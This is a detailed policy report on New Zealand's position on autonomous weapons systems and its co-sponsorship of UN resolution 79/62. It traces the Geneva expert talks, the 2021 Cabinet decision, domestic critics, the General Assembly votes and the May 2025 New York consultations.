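# New Zealand and United Nations Resolution 79/62 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

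## Autonomous weapons and the two United Nations forums that discuss them

In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, which convened two days of talks in New York on weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision. New Zealand was one of the 16 states that tabled it, although it already took part in an expert group in Geneva that had worked on the same weapons since 2017. New Zealand's stated aim is binding law, which an Assembly resolution cannot make. It supported the resolution mainly because of how the two forums reach decisions.

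### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the minute that set the country's policy, uses this understanding of the term, which is close to the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A person may still decide whether, where and when to launch the weapon, but does not choose the particular vehicle, building or human being that it strikes.

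There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report on governments' views, records disagreement on basic points. One view was that artificial intelligence could be one of the defining features, and another was that a weapon can be autonomous without it. Several governments wanted to disregard human input that makes no material difference to how the weapon selects or engages its target. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, his briefing to the New York talks as chair of the Geneva group, Robert in den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has intervened. He thought "Probably not", but left open where to draw the line.

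The New Zealand minute describes autonomy as a spectrum that runs from "existing acceptable systems" to future weapons intended to work completely outside human control, with the risks generally rising along it. Air and missile defences are near the existing end. Several states told the Secretary-General that certain of these should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that the systems are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic, so a given input always produces the same response, and that armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy. Further along the spectrum are armed drones that find and strike targets by themselves. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that such drones have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

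New Zealand's definition contains no exemption for defensive systems. A missile-defence battery in automatic mode selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so the definition seems to cover it. The Cabinet dealt with this by treating some autonomous weapons as acceptable. Anyone who uses such a wide definition cannot simply call for a ban on everything it covers.

The UN calls the subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but New Zealand omits "lethal". In its submission for the Secretary-General's report, New Zealand (2024) explained that lethality is not a formal term of the law of war, and that it is concerned with the use of force, whether or not a particular system is lethal. Other governments added that lethality depends more on how a weapon is used than on its design, and that force can break the law without killing anyone. A machine could do so by maiming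 a civilian or wrecking a water plant. Some states want to keep the word because they see it as marking a system's capacity to apply lethal force. The choice could matter in a treaty, since a government might argue that the rules did not cover a weapon built to destroy equipment because it was not "lethal".

### The three rules at issue

The legal debate concerns three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and other protected people and objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

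Almost everyone agrees that these rules cover autonomous weapons, but not on whether people can use such weapons and still obey the rules. In its submission, New Zealand gives reasons for doubt. A soldier can become *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for instance through wounds or surrender) in a moment, and recognising this requires interpreting the situation. Proportionality is harder still, because a commander has to weigh expected harm against expected advantage, and New Zealand doubts that anyone can easily break that judgement down into instructions for a machine. Without a sound judgement of proportionality, it is also difficult to work out which precautions an attack needs.

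The Secretary-General's report also includes the opposing argument that autonomous weapons might be more precise than the alternatives and might avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. I don't think anyone has to settle which side is right in general, because meeting the same three rules is a very different task for a system that fires on incoming missiles over open water than for one that looks for gunmen in a crowded town.

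States find it harder to agree on whether a new treaty is needed. Several hold that IHL already prohibits any weapon that cannot comply with it, and that a new treaty would therefore add nothing. Others want one because no existing instrument deals specifically with these weapons or settles how much human control the three rules require.

### The weapons convention in Geneva

States have debated autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The main treaty contains general provisions on membership and procedure. The prohibitions and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, any party may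 propose a further protocol at any time. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent for opponents of autonomous weapons, because states banned the lasers before anyone had used them. But states have not adopted a new protocol since the one on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

One reason for the long gap may be that the CCW's 128 member states, called High Contracting Parties, make decisions by consensus, so in practice a single government can block the rest. For example, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" when the parties met in November 2026, and the others settled for "elaborate".

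Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, points to Article 8 of the convention as a way round this, at least for the first step. A state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol, and he must then ask all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, which now means 65, a negotiating conference follows, and states outside the convention may attend it. That majority might exist. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 70 parties that had spoken in favour of negotiating on the basis of the Geneva group's text. But supporting negotiations in a speech does not commit a government to vote for a conference over the objections of Russia or the United States, and many of these governments were asking for a consensus outcome.

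In den Bosch defended consensus at the New York talks, saying that the CCW's members include all the major military powers and that he would rather take longer to reach an agreement "with everybody on board" than have a quick one that few of those powers support. This is a serious argument, since a treaty does little about autonomous weapons if the states that build them stay out. But consensus also lets those states delay or weaken the rules for as long as they like.

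The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. The parties set it up in 2016, and it began meeting in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirmed that IHL matters for these technologies but created no new obligations. In 2023 the parties gave the group its most important instructions and its first three-year mandate. They asked it to reach consensus on the "elements" of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", and to report by the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, preferably finishing its work before the end of 2025.

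In the group's mandate, "elements" are parts of a text, short of a draft treaty. An "instrument" could be a legally binding protocol or a political declaration, and the phrase about its nature allows either. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore agree to the same sentence. It also meant that the group could do everything the parties had asked without settling whether the instrument should be legally binding. In den Bosch made this point in New York when he described a legally binding instrument as beyond the group's present mandate.

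### The General Assembly in New York

The General Assembly has a different membership and makes decisions differently. All 193 UN members belong to it, and each has one vote (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, *The GA Handbook*, 2017). Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee and then to the full Assembly, where they can pass by vote even if the most powerful states object.

The General Assembly's universal membership is a large part of its appeal for New Zealand. In its 2024 submission, New Zealand contrasted this with the CCW, which then had 126 parties, most of them in the "Global North". Roughly a third of UN members are outside the convention. They can attend the Geneva expert group as observers, but must join the CCW to take part in its decisions. New Zealand also argued that strengthening international rules in an inclusive way protects smaller states. It did not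 propose leaving the Geneva group, which it called a useful forum.

Russia objected to the move to New York. In the United Nations record of the First Committee's 2023 debate, its delegation called the Geneva group "the only and best forum" for the subject and accused the draft before the committee of undermining it. Several states told the Secretary-General, more mildly, that parallel processes could split the work. Others said that discussion outside the Geneva group could bring in more countries and more topics, especially if it supported the group.

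The Assembly has wider reach but less legal force. The UN Charter gives it the power to make recommendations on disarmament, but these resolutions do not bind any state, even those that vote for them. It can direct work within the UN by asking the Secretary-General for a report or putting an item on its own agenda. It could also start negotiations on a treaty, as at least one government suggested to the Secretary-General, though the treaty would bind only the states that later chose to join.

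Sponsorship of a draft has to be read the same way. Under United Nations guidelines on draft proposals, states that sign up before submission appear by name on the draft. Others can join until it is adopted, and in the Assembly Hall they do so by pressing a button. A sponsor publicly endorses the text, and other governments will expect it to vote for the draft and defend the wording. It takes on no legal duty and need not change its weapons policy or pay for anything. It could also sponsor a draft that calls for talks without wanting them to produce a treaty. The states that table a draft have shown somewhat more commitment than those that press the button on the day, since they put their names to it before they could know how the vote would go.

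### Resolution 78/241 and the Secretary-General's report

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, on 22 December 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports a vote of 152 in favour and four against, with 11 abstentions. New Zealand co-sponsored the resolution (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

The UN General Assembly's two-page text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is fairly cautious and contains no call for a treaty. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It also acknowledged that new technologies might in some circumstances help to protect civilians. It stressed an urgent need to address the problem "in particular through" the Geneva group, which fits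 poorly with Russia's charge that the sponsors meant to undermine that group.

The resolution's practical effect was to put lethal autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session and to have the Secretary-General collect states' views and report back. He was to ask about humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, and about the role of humans in the use of force. The ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry could also send in views.

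The resulting report, A/79/88, came out in July 2024 and runs to 179 pages, most of which are the replies. More than 40 states answered individually, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and New Zealand. The summary at the front makes it hard to count how many states held each position, because it attributes most positions to "several States" or does not say who held them. It does show broad interest in a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. Governments remained divided on whether a new treaty was needed.

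António Guterres, then Secretary-General, went further in his own conclusions, writing that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives were "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He repeated his call for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 and urged the CCW's parties to finish the Geneva group's mandate as soon as possible. He also encouraged the Assembly to continue considering the subject, and suggested that states might hold informal consultations on the matters in his report. The Assembly arranged these consultations five months later in resolution 79/62.

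## What New Zealand wants a treaty to say

New Zealand settled its position on autonomous weapons on 16 November 2021, at a meeting of the Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee chaired by the Labour prime minister, Jacinda Ardern. Until then, according to Human Rights Watch, officials had spent years "in listening mode" while successive foreign ministers could not decide whether to support new law. The National-led government that took office in late 2023 kept the position, so the 2021 decision still determines what the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) asks for abroad.

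### The Cabinet decision of 2021

The ministers agreed that the world urgently needed new rules and limits on developing and using autonomous weapons. They were worried about legal, ethical and security risks, but they also wanted rules "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". According to the Cabinet minute, they noted that many militaries were pursuing such weapons, including those of New Zealand's close partners. New Zealand takes a harder line on nuclear weapons, which MFAT's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* calls "unlawful and illegitimate".

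The treaty the ministers had in mind would expressly prohibit autonomous weapons "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". It would subject other autonomous weapons to controls or positive obligations, such as a duty to supervise the weapon. These would have to ensure sufficient human control or oversight throughout a weapon's life cycle, and could be stricter for weapons with more autonomy.

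The other points cover how New Zealand would pursue these goals. It would advocate a legally binding instrument, but also support non-binding guidelines, declarations and norms "without prejudice to the future adoption of legally binding measures". It would back efforts to strengthen weapons reviews, the legal checks states make before adopting a new weapon. It would press for a "forward-leaning" mandate for the Geneva expert group at the weapons convention's Review Conference that December. It would also seek a leadership role in building a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups, both within the convention and in "any other credible fora that emerge". That last phrase left room for a later move to the General Assembly.

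Nearly all of these are commitments to diplomatic effort. The decision does not limit what the New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF) may buy or use.

Phil Twyford, then minister for disarmament and arms control, used stronger language when he announced the policy. In the text that Inside Government published, he called a future in which machines make the decision to kill "abhorrent and inconsistent with New Zealand's interests and values". He also promised that New Zealand's forces would still have systems compatible with those of key defence partners and be able to operate alongside them, and that the technology sector could keep developing AI for peaceful purposes.

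Public opinion was closer to Twyford's language than to the detail of the policy. MFAT commissioned the polling firm Colmar Brunton to survey 2,000 people in 2021, and 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. Human Rights Watch reports that opposition was stronger among women (81%) than men (62%), and that opponents outnumbered supporters in every demographic group. Many respondents were worried about crossing a moral line. The survey is good evidence that a treaty would be popular in New Zealand, but weaker evidence that this one would be, since most respondents opposed autonomous weapons in general and the Cabinet was willing to keep some of them. However, few respondents were probably thinking of naval missile defences when they answered.

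### What the new government kept

The new government reconfirmed the position in January 2024. RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024) reports that officials had briefed ministers that New Zealand needed to keep its access to technology relevant to national security and to interoperability with security partners. Officials wanted human oversight to accompany that access, so that commanders could apply the rules on distinction and proportionality and people would be held accountable for violations. The 2021 policy included both concerns, and the briefing suggests that interoperability mattered to the new ministers at least as much as to their predecessors.

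New Zealand's May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General is the fullest public account of its position. The submission rejected a blanket ban because autonomous weapons that meet ethical and legal requirements "may offer legitimate military benefits", and because a ban would not be constructive or gain broad support "at this time". The second reason is tactical and could change with the politics, but the first would still apply even if every other government supported a ban.

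New Zealand's doubt that machines can judge proportionality goes beyond sensors and data. A commander also draws on operational experience, law and ethics, and has to estimate how events will develop and what a strike would contribute to the whole operation. Suppose a bridge is worth attacking at noon because an enemy column is about to cross it. By one o'clock the column has gone and refugees are using the bridge. The bridge looks the same to a sensor, but attacking it would now bring no military advantage and would be expected to cause more harm.

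One defence of autonomous weapons is that the commander makes this judgement before launch, so the machine need not. This works only while the commander's assumptions stay true, perhaps a few minutes in a busy town and much longer in an empty stretch of sea. New Zealand's argument therefore supports limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate without a fresh human decision. New Zealand proposes no such limits in its submission. It asks for "sufficient" human control or oversight and acknowledges that states are still some way from agreeing what level is enough.

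New Zealand supports weapons reviews and wants to strengthen them but, unlike some governments, considers them insufficient without specific rules. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct these reviews to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. States have no common standards for a review and no duty to share the results, so two governments could examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions without anyone else knowing. Reviews also take place before use, and may not reliably show how a weapon with some kinds of autonomy will behave on a given occasion.

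New Zealand also argued that the law of war depends on holding people responsible, and that it is unclear how to do this when a machine has selected the target. Even if a weapon could make sound legal judgements, it would still be unclear who should answer for its violations. New Zealand was concerned that biased data behind targeting algorithms could lead to breaches of human rights law and the law of war, and that police forces in some countries would eventually use these weapons at home.

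The wording of the proposed prohibition has changed slightly since 2021, when the Cabinet wanted to ban weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal *or* ethical requirements. The ban proposed in the 2024 submission covers weapons that cannot comply with the law of war "*and* fail to meet relevant ethical requirements". Read strictly, this would not cover a weapon that was lawful but unethical. The change is probably loose drafting, because under the next paragraph of the submission weapons are acceptable only if they meet both kinds of requirement. But in a 2024 statement to the Geneva group, MFAT asked for a prohibition based on the law of war and said only that ethical concerns "should be duly reflected". Other delegations could reasonably ask whether New Zealand would ban a weapon on ethical grounds alone.

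### A ship's gun and a drone that looks for people

As an illustration, take two weapons at different points on the spectrum and put New Zealand's test to each.

Some New Zealand navy ships carry an anti-missile gun, the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, which has been in service for decades. In reply to an official information request, NZDF (2025) described it as the only autonomous weapon system it employs. In automatic mode, the gun detects objects approaching the ship at high speed and fires at them without waiting for a person. The crew know what kind of object triggers it, its range is short, and they can turn it off. Far out at sea, very few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile. The gun therefore seems to pass the test, and a treaty of the kind New Zealand wants would regulate it, for instance with rules on when a crew may select automatic mode.

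Near a busy airport, the crew could be less sure of what might fly into the gun's path, so the effects of the same gun would be harder to predict. New Zealand describes its prohibition as one on weapon systems, but whether a system is predictable enough depends partly on where people use it. The regulations would presumably have to take location into account.

A hypothetical drone circles over ten square kilometres of farmland for an hour and attacks anyone whose heat signature and outline match those of a person carrying a rifle. Its commander can predict that it will attack whatever fits the profile, but not whether that will be a soldier, a farmer out shooting rabbits, or a soldier who is about to surrender. This use of the drone could not comply with the rule of distinction, and New Zealand's test would rule it out.

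The same drone could instead be sent for ten minutes over a section of front line that every civilian has left, with an operator who can call it back. The danger to farmers would mostly be gone, but the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers would remain. Whether the drone is "sufficiently" predictable would depend on an error rate that New Zealand has not specified. If a later model could recognise surrender reliably, the legal objection would weaken further, but the ethical question of whether a machine should pick out a person to kill at all would remain. In its submission, New Zealand listed human dignity, "including of the combatant", among the outstanding questions and observed that views differ. The test therefore gives no clear answer in the case that Twyford called abhorrent.

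*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a different rule, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, and those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Türk's rule would ban the drone however accurate it became, but not the gun, at least while it was shooting at missiles. This rule is much easier to apply than New Zealand's test. But it would also forbid a machine that turned out to harm fewer bystanders than artillery does, and some governments would refuse to join for that reason. New Zealand's test might attract more governments, but largely because it would let them judge their own weapons.

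### Objections at home

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots immediately welcomed the 2021 policy as a good basis, but regretted that it did not mention a prohibition on weapons that target humans. The campaign's *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* called such a prohibition "absolutely essential".

The campaign also objected to the support for interim measures. It feared that states that see autonomous weapons as a path to dominance would encourage guidelines and declarations to delay anything effective. A government that has signed a declaration can say it has acted, then ask for time to see whether the declaration works.

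In early 2024 New Zealand endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments led by the United States. The government has answered critics by saying that such initiatives help states share good practice and build norms, and are interim measures on the way to binding rules. MFAT told the Geneva group the same year that they "are not a substitute for new rules and limits".

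The reply addresses New Zealand's own intentions, and the country's later conduct supports it, since New Zealand helped to table resolution 79/62 within months of endorsing the declaration. But the campaign's objection was about what other states would do with interim measures. The United States is one of about a dozen countries that oppose a binding instrument, according to a Stop Killer Robots statement quoted by Edwards. New Zealand therefore sees the declaration as a step towards a treaty that the declaration's main sponsor does not want. This doesn't show that the declaration has delayed a treaty, because the United States might well have opposed one anyway.

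New Zealand has been selective about voluntary measures. It attended the 2023 and 2024 summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) but, unlike its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, endorsed neither summit's final document. RNZ's *Where does NZ stand on killer drones?* (2025) quotes Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who sits on a global commission on military AI, as saying that signing up was "not a great ask". Walsh had urged New Zealand diplomats to get their government to do more about military AI. He found it "surprising and disappointing" that it was not doing so, and thought the country "less and less engaged" with the problem. Twyford, by then in opposition, saw no evidence that the government was making the subject a priority. The government had not appointed a disarmament minister. Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister responsible, answered that "New Zealand's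 voice is clear". The government explained that initiatives on military AI had multiplied and that it was concentrating on the UN and the US-led declaration. That is a reasonable way for a small foreign ministry to set priorities, though Walsh has a point that endorsing the summit documents would have taken little extra work.

The campaign's remaining reservation was that the policy contained no national law. It argued that a treaty would take years and that New Zealand could prohibit or regulate the weapons at home in the meantime. Human Rights Watch also thought domestic legislation had "serious merit" and could add momentum abroad.

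Ministers have instead offered assurances. Judith Collins, then defence minister, said in April 2025 that New Zealand would not have drones that "use AI to go around hunting people" and that a human should always be in charge, according to RNZ's *'There should always be a human in charge'* (2025). In notes for a speech the following month, she wrote that there was "no intention for New Zealand to purchase this capability", referring to lethal autonomous weapons, according to RNZ's *Defence spoke to tech company behind US-Mexico border security towers* (2025). Her successor, Chris Penk, announced plans in July 2026 to look for long-range strike drones worth up to $300 million, which 1News' *Govt eyes long-range strike drones, seeks Kiwi-made solutions* (2026) describes as human-operated and non-autonomous.

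Collins's assurance rules out the imaginary drone much more clearly than the treaty position does. If the government means it, New Zealand could ask for a ban on weapons that target people without giving up anything it plans to own. Its reasons for not asking would then have to be diplomatic or concern what its partners own. But a minister can easily withdraw an assurance, which was the campaign's argument for a law.

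### The paused working group

Terms like "sufficient human control" need considerable clarification, and in 2021 the Cabinet expected an informal working group to help provide it. MFAT brought together officials from the foreign and defence ministries, the NZDF and the police with eight outside members, including academics and computer scientists. The group was to meet online for four days a year, with an initial mandate of twelve months.

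MFAT paused the group in July 2024, two months after sending its submission to the UN. RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024) gives two explanations. MFAT told the members that the reason was "resourcing constraints", but conceded to RNZ that the only financial costs were small payments to the outside members. McClay said that international progress was disappointingly slow. Tom Gregory, a member from the University of Auckland, pointed out that AI-equipped weapons were just then appearing on battlefields, and said he knew of no other group giving the government such expert advice on them.

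MFAT and McClay both denied that pausing the group signalled a change in priorities, and New Zealand's formal position stayed the same. But slow talks in Geneva are a poor reason for New Zealand to stop working out what it wants from them. MFAT still lists the group as "currently paused" on its policy page.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 New Zealand sent the Secretary-General another submission, MFAT's *New Zealand*, on military uses of AI in general. The submission left the position on autonomous weapons unchanged and referred readers to the earlier document. For military AI as a whole, it asked only for shared understandings and norms, not a treaty. It also said the NZDF intends to pursue opportunities to use AI to improve its operations and stay interoperable with partners.

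New Zealand therefore wants binding law for weapons that select and engage targets themselves, and only norms for AI that helps people to do so. The two may soon be hard to tell apart. In a briefing on defence technology after 2035, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence (2026) expects algorithms to detect, classify and prioritise targets, while people verify and authorise. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon under New Zealand's definition, because a person still has to approve the attack. But if that person has five seconds and no independent information, the approval may make little difference to what the weapon hits. A treaty would have to specify what counts as human intervention, or states could avoid its rules by adding a nominal approval step.

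The ministry develops such briefings independently of ministers, and they are not government policy. This one contains an idea that would fit the treaty position, "human accountability by design", which means building accountability and compliance with the law into a system when the armed forces acquire it. RNZ's *'Machines will play an increasing role in targeting'* (2026) quotes the briefing's warning about how hard the trade-offs could become if "partner positions begin to deviate from international norms". New Zealand's policy assumes that it can press for strict rules and remain interoperable with the forces of countries that may reject them.

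The Cabinet position does not appear to have changed in 2026, and the NZDF has not yet turned it into detailed guidance. In June NZDF (2026) told another requester that it had no doctrine to guide drone development. It was preparing a concept for robotic and autonomous systems, with policy standards and a legal framework, and expected to complete it by December.

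## Resolution 79/62 and the New York consultations

The Cabinet's 2021 policy left New Zealand's diplomats free to work outside the weapons convention. By 2024 Austria was trying to open a second forum at the General Assembly, and New Zealand was already following Austria's lead. That April, New Zealand endorsed the chair's summary of Austria's Vienna conference on autonomous weapons, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Six months later both countries sponsored the draft that became resolution 79/62.

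### The sponsors

The draft resolution, A/C.1/79/L.77, is dated 18 October 2024. The UN General Assembly's catalogue entry lists 16 sponsors: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Ireland, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Switzerland, and Trinidad and Tobago. Another 12 joined later, including Norway, Croatia, Ecuador, Malawi and the State of Palestine.

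Few of the original 16 have much military power. Belgium was the only NATO member among them and New Zealand the only member of the Five Eyes. But three of the 16, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland, were closely involved in the work in Geneva. The following May, in den Bosch told the New York talks that their delegates and an Australian were serving as his "Friends of the Chair", who collect other governments' views for him. These states would have been unlikely choices for that role if they had wanted to wreck the Geneva group, as Russia's complaint about the 2023 resolution implied they did.

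In the First Committee that October, Kate de Boer, an adviser at New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, called the country "a main sponsor" of the resolution and argued that the risks of these weapons deserved "the attention and consideration of the full United Nations membership". Her speech, the ministry's *United Nations General Assembly*, does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons. She gave the subject only a paragraph in a statement that also covered cluster munitions, landmines and the arms trade, so the omission probably means little.

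New Zealand can fairly be called a "main sponsor" because it was named on the original draft, but that doesn't show how much of the text it wrote. The 16 names are in alphabetical order, and New Zealand itself treated the initiative as Austria's. On 13 November Lucy Duncan, its ambassador in Geneva, told the weapons convention's parties that New Zealand had "again supported Austria's resolution". She called the New York talks "complementary" to the expert group and expected them to add momentum and inclusivity (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention*, 2024).

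### What the Assembly decided

Much of the resolution repeats concerns from the year before, such as an arms race and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The UN General Assembly also welcomed the large number of replies in the Secretary-General's report, and noted a "broadly shared view" in them that the world had to deal with the problem urgently. Many of those who replied were impatient with the expert group in Geneva. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many governments and campaign groups were frustrated that the group had made no notable progress after years of deliberation.

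The Assembly nevertheless supported the group and called for it to finish its mandate as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025. In doing so, it was only endorsing a deadline that the convention's parties had already set.

On a treaty, the Assembly only noted "the repeated calls by the Secretary-General" for states to conclude negotiations on a legally binding instrument. "Notes" is a neutral verb in UN drafting, so voting for that sentence did not mean endorsing the calls. The Assembly itself did not demand a treaty or start negotiations on one. New Zealand had therefore sponsored a text considerably weaker than its own policy. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) called it "extremely disappointing" that the Assembly had not moved to launch negotiations, but welcomed the resolution as a small step forward.

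The resolution's new element was the meeting in New York. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reproduces the two paragraphs that created it. In paragraph 7, the Assembly decided to hold open informal consultations in 2025 on the Secretary-General's report, "in full complementarity with" the Geneva group's mandate and in support of it. States could also discuss proposals and other points in the report that the group had not yet covered in detail. Paragraph 9 set the length at two days and opened the meeting to the full participation of all UN members and observer states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

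This wording suited governments that disagreed. Those wary of New York could treat the meeting as support for the Geneva talks, while those that wanted more could use it to raise human rights and ethics, which the expert group had mostly left aside. The meeting could not make decisions, since its stated purpose was to further "understanding".

### Why the talks lasted only two days

Minor (2024), in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, attributes the two-day limit to "a concerted push" by states that opposed discussions outside the weapons convention. Minor presumes that these states worried about where a larger Assembly process might lead, because they could not veto its results. Stop Killer Robots similarly says that a small number of "highly-militarised states" demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope.

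Neither account names the states, and the two are not really independent, because Minor was writing for Article 36, an advocacy group that belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The accounts are still believable. Seven months after the draft went to the committee, 21 governments publicly opposed a process outside Geneva, and at least one of them had probably pressed the point while the text could still be changed.

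The sponsors could have refused, since the draft would have passed easily without these governments. They probably accepted the limit because they wanted the larger military powers to attend. Minor also describes a more general reluctance, with states ranging "from the cautious to the extremely resistant" about taking any discussions out of the convention, so some of the caution may have come from governments friendly to the resolution.

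### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to three, with 13 abstentions. On 2 December the full Assembly adopted it by 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, and nine members did not vote. New Zealand voted in favour.

Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against Resolution 79/62, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Russia probably did so because it objected to a "parallel" track, as it had in 2023 and did again at the New York talks in May 2025. Belarus and North Korea are Russian allies.

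The 15 abstaining states were more varied: China, India, Israel, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine, Fiji, Nicaragua and Syria. Minor suggests that fear of armed conflict, and a wish to keep military options open, could explain the geographical pattern of some abstentions. This fits the six eastern European states, since Ukraine is at war with Russia and the other five worry that they could be attacked next. Minor sees several other abstentions as part of a longer-standing resistance to limits on weapons development.

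All five members of the Five Eyes voted in favour, including the United States, which opposes a binding treaty. It could do so because the Assembly had only noted the Secretary-General's calls for one. Human Rights Watch argues in *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) that the record number of votes in favour highlights the urgent need to open negotiations. The vote is weak evidence for that, because it shows that 166 governments were willing to hold, or at least tolerate, two days of talks. The number that wanted a treaty was certainly smaller.

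### Two days in May 2025

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025 in Conference Room 1 at UN headquarters. António Guterres opened them with a video message, in which he described them as a chance to "discuss and overcome" governments' concerns. After a briefing by in den Bosch on the Geneva group, delegates discussed the legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical aspects of autonomous weapons in turn. Outside experts spoke first in each session.

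Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* reports that 96 states took part, about half of the UN's membership. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists fewer than 40 of them individually as speakers. The rest presumably came to listen or relied on group statements, such as the European Union's. Listening may have been worthwhile for small missions with nobody in Geneva who follows the subject.

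Acheson (2025) reports in *It’s Time to Write the Rules on AWS* that most participants strongly supported a binding treaty, while a few delegations thought "faithful implementation" of the existing law of war was enough. Acheson gives no tally and wrote for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that wants a ban. The claim is plausible for those who spoke, since the keenest governments spoke repeatedly, but it is weaker evidence of what the silent states thought.

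The sharper dispute was about where to hold the discussion. Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to a parallel track, and Australia delivered the statement of the 21 governments, which also included Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. They argued that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards". The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives their reasons: the Geneva group had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise, any state could attend it as an observer, and it offered the best chance of an outcome that all states might accept. They wanted to use the New York meeting to tell other countries about the Geneva group and invite them to join the convention.

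Sixteen of these 21 governments had voted for the resolution in December, and the other five had abstained. They were being consistent, as they quoted with approval the passage about supporting the Geneva group's mandate and seem to have voted for the talks on the understanding that the talks would lead to nothing further. They could also point out that Trinidad and Tobago, one of the 16 states that tabled the resolution, had recently joined the convention.

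Other governments doubted that the Geneva talks could produce results. Egypt pointed out that technology had moved much faster than diplomacy, and asked whether states were chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate. Brazil complained of a "diminishing culture of consensus", in which some states behave as if they had a veto over even the agenda. In den Bosch was more relaxed about the New York meeting than the 21 governments were. He told the meeting that initiatives outside his group broadened the discussion by raising topics the group had neither the mandate nor enough meeting days to cover.

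Delegates did discuss some of those topics, including the use of autonomous weapons by police and border forces and the effects biased data could have in a targeting system. Malawi warned that algorithms could become a catalyst for killing driven by hatred over skin colour, gender or race. A speaker from the UN's disarmament research institute suggested larger and more inclusive datasets as a remedy. Acheson objects that this would give militaries and police even more data about people who never agreed to it. Better data might make a machine misidentify fewer members of a minority, but it would not address the objection that no machine should select people as targets.

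### New Zealand's part in the talks

New Zealand had written to the Secretary-General about both biased data and police use a year earlier, so it had something to contribute to these discussions. The speakers' list does not include it in any of the five thematic sessions. It is listed once, between Norway and Russia, in the exchange after in den Bosch's briefing on the first morning.

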